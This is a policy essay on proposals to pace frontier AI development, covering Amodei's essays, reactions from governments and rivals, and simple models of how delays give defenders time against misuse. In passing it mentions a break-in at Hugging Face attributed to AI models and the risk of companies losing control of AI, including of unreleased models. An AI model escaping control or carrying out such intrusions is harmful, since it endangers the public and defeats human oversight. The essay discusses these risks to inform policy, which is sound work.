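In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His essay links to a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". He gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors, which he thinks has sped up progress sharply since about the summer. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face convinced him that more capable models behaving the same way could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to 12 months.

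Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. They can learn far more from today's models. He argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time well.

His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

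Amodei worries mostly about losing control of AI, and his plans for the extra time reflect this. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists these plans as improving day-to-day operations, making models behave as intended, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. Better testing could strengthen safeguards against misuse, but none of this work would patch a hospital's computers. Slowing frontier AI development would reduce misuse mainly by delaying dangerous capabilities.

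According to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A serious argument for this position is that if American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, the United States could lose its lead, and its defenders might not see a new hacking ability until it was used in an attack. The Chinese reaction was also hostile, with the state-run *Global Times* calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

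Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. On this view, a company that holds back a model when it finds a problem does not need its rivals to slow down too. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei answers that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

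Amodei shares some of Trump's concern. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he does not want China to overtake the United States and its allies because of a slowdown, and that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published the year before Amodei's essay, gives another reason to doubt voluntary slowdowns: militaries want abilities such as hacking, and each country would suspect the others of continuing development in secret. Evaluators inside companies could ease that suspicion, but only about companies that let them in.

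### What companies have done since

Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again rejected a complete pause and outlined a law for frontier developers. Diario TI reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose specific thresholds.

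Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

Waits of 14 or 90 days are short compared with a year or two. Suppose a company produces a new leading model every six months, and all work stops during each wait. A 14-day wait would slow the company by about 7%, and a 90-day wait by about a third. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would continue the research.

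Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify the six-week delay, since only Anthropic knows the original and new dates. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These releases matter because customers can misuse a model only after they get access to it. The delay is therefore less relevant to misuse than Anthropic's decision to keep some newer models from general release until its misuse filters improve.

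### Does a delay help if nobody prepares?

A delay reduces exposure only if defenders start work before it ends. Count in months from the day a capability first appears in a frontier model. If defenders start at month s, need D months to prepare, and the diffusion lag is L, then

exposure = max(0, s + D − L)

The hospital in the earlier example needs 12 months to strengthen its systems, and the lag is five months.

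| Situation | s | D | L | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital starts at once | 0 | 12 | 5 | 7 months |
| Nonproliferation adds six months to the lag | 0 | 12 | 11 | 1 month |
| A forecast lets the hospital start six months early | −6 | 12 | 5 | 1 month |
| Government help halves the work | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 month |
| Hospital waits until the capability spreads | 5 | 12 | 5 | 12 months |
| Hospital waits, and the lag is six months longer | 11 | 12 | 11 | 12 months |

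Toner recommends lengthening the buffer through both a longer lag and better forecasts. Slowing the spread, forecasting the danger and preparing faster are equally useful to a hospital that acts in time. But if the hospital waits to prepare until attackers have the capability, a longer lag only postpones the same 12 months of exposure.

During Project Glasswing, Anthropic found flaws in open-source software far faster than maintainers fixed them, which suggests that early access alone is not enough to prepare defenders. More reviewers and maintainers might have helped more than a longer head start with the same staff.

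### What if several threats arrive at once?

Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI creates several new kinds of misuse within a few years, especially alongside economic disruption and international conflict. Suppose a new threat appears at the frontier every six months and reaches attackers six months later. A single team of defenders deals with the threats in order and needs 12 months for each. The table shows how many months people are exposed to each threat under different policies.

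| Threat | No change | Spread takes six months longer | New threats come half as often | Two teams of defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Nonproliferation reduces exposure to every threat, but exposure is still six months longer with each new threat because the defensive team keeps falling further behind. Slowing the frontier or adding a second team stops this growth. Resilience can therefore be enough if defensive capacity grows as fast as the number of threats. If it cannot, there is a case for slowing AI even if each threat is manageable on its own.

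The example leaves out defences that work against many threats at once, such as firewalls and cleaner indoor air. These would shorten the queue. Software and biology also need different specialists, so one team would not have to handle everything, but the two fields would still compete for the same government's money and attention.

Slowing frontier AI development would not help with every surprise. Toner mentions that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. If those models were already open, there would be no buffer in which to prepare defences.

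### What if other developers catch up?

If American companies reach a dangerous capability six months later than planned but open models still reach it on the original date, defenders gain nothing and lose the chance to study the capability in a closed model first.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they partly depend on American progress. They can copy proven methods and train on American models' answers. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

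These figures suggest a rough limit on what the United States could gain by slowing down alone. Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous capability in January 2028. Chinese companies would reach it around July 2028 by following them, or by about February 2029 on their own. If American companies waited two years, Chinese companies would get there first, and defenders would gain only about seven months to prepare for Chinese open-weight models with that capability. This estimate could be too low if a chip shortage held Chinese companies back further.

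In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. His estimate of many years is for keeping AI under control, but some defences against misuse would take much less time.

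ChinaTalk also considers having American companies keep developing models but wait longer before releasing them. If Chinese companies gain about six months by following American ones, an extra six-month wait would deprive them of roughly six months of new models to learn from. The gap might then stay the same or even widen. Delaying release addresses misuse better than slowing training does, because selected defenders can use a new model while attackers wait. It would do less about the danger Amodei emphasises, since a company could still lose control of an unreleased model.

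### Which numbers matter?

Each proposal depends on different measurements.

| Proposal | What it depends on | Current figures |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | How long capabilities take to spread | Open models trail by four to seven months on most tests |
| Nonproliferation | How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper | Training costs fall by a factor of about 3 to 60 a year |
| Preparing during the delay | How long defences take | A median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw, more than two decades for American DNA screening |
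| Slowing the frontier | How far behind other developers are | Chinese companies trail by six to seven months, or 13 to 14 without following |

If training costs stopped falling, Toner's main objection to nonproliferation would be much weaker. If open models caught up within weeks, even a well-run Project Glasswing would have little time to help, and defenders would have to prepare from forecasts instead. A much longer American lead would make it more useful for the United States to slow down alone.

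The time it takes to put defences in place supports different policies for software and biology. Delaying the spread of AI by a few months would give defenders several times the median time needed to patch a software flaw, though some hospitals or factories might need a year. DNA screening has taken decades, so in biology a delay that short helps mostly with work that is already close to finished, such as filling a stockpile or bringing a screening rule into force.
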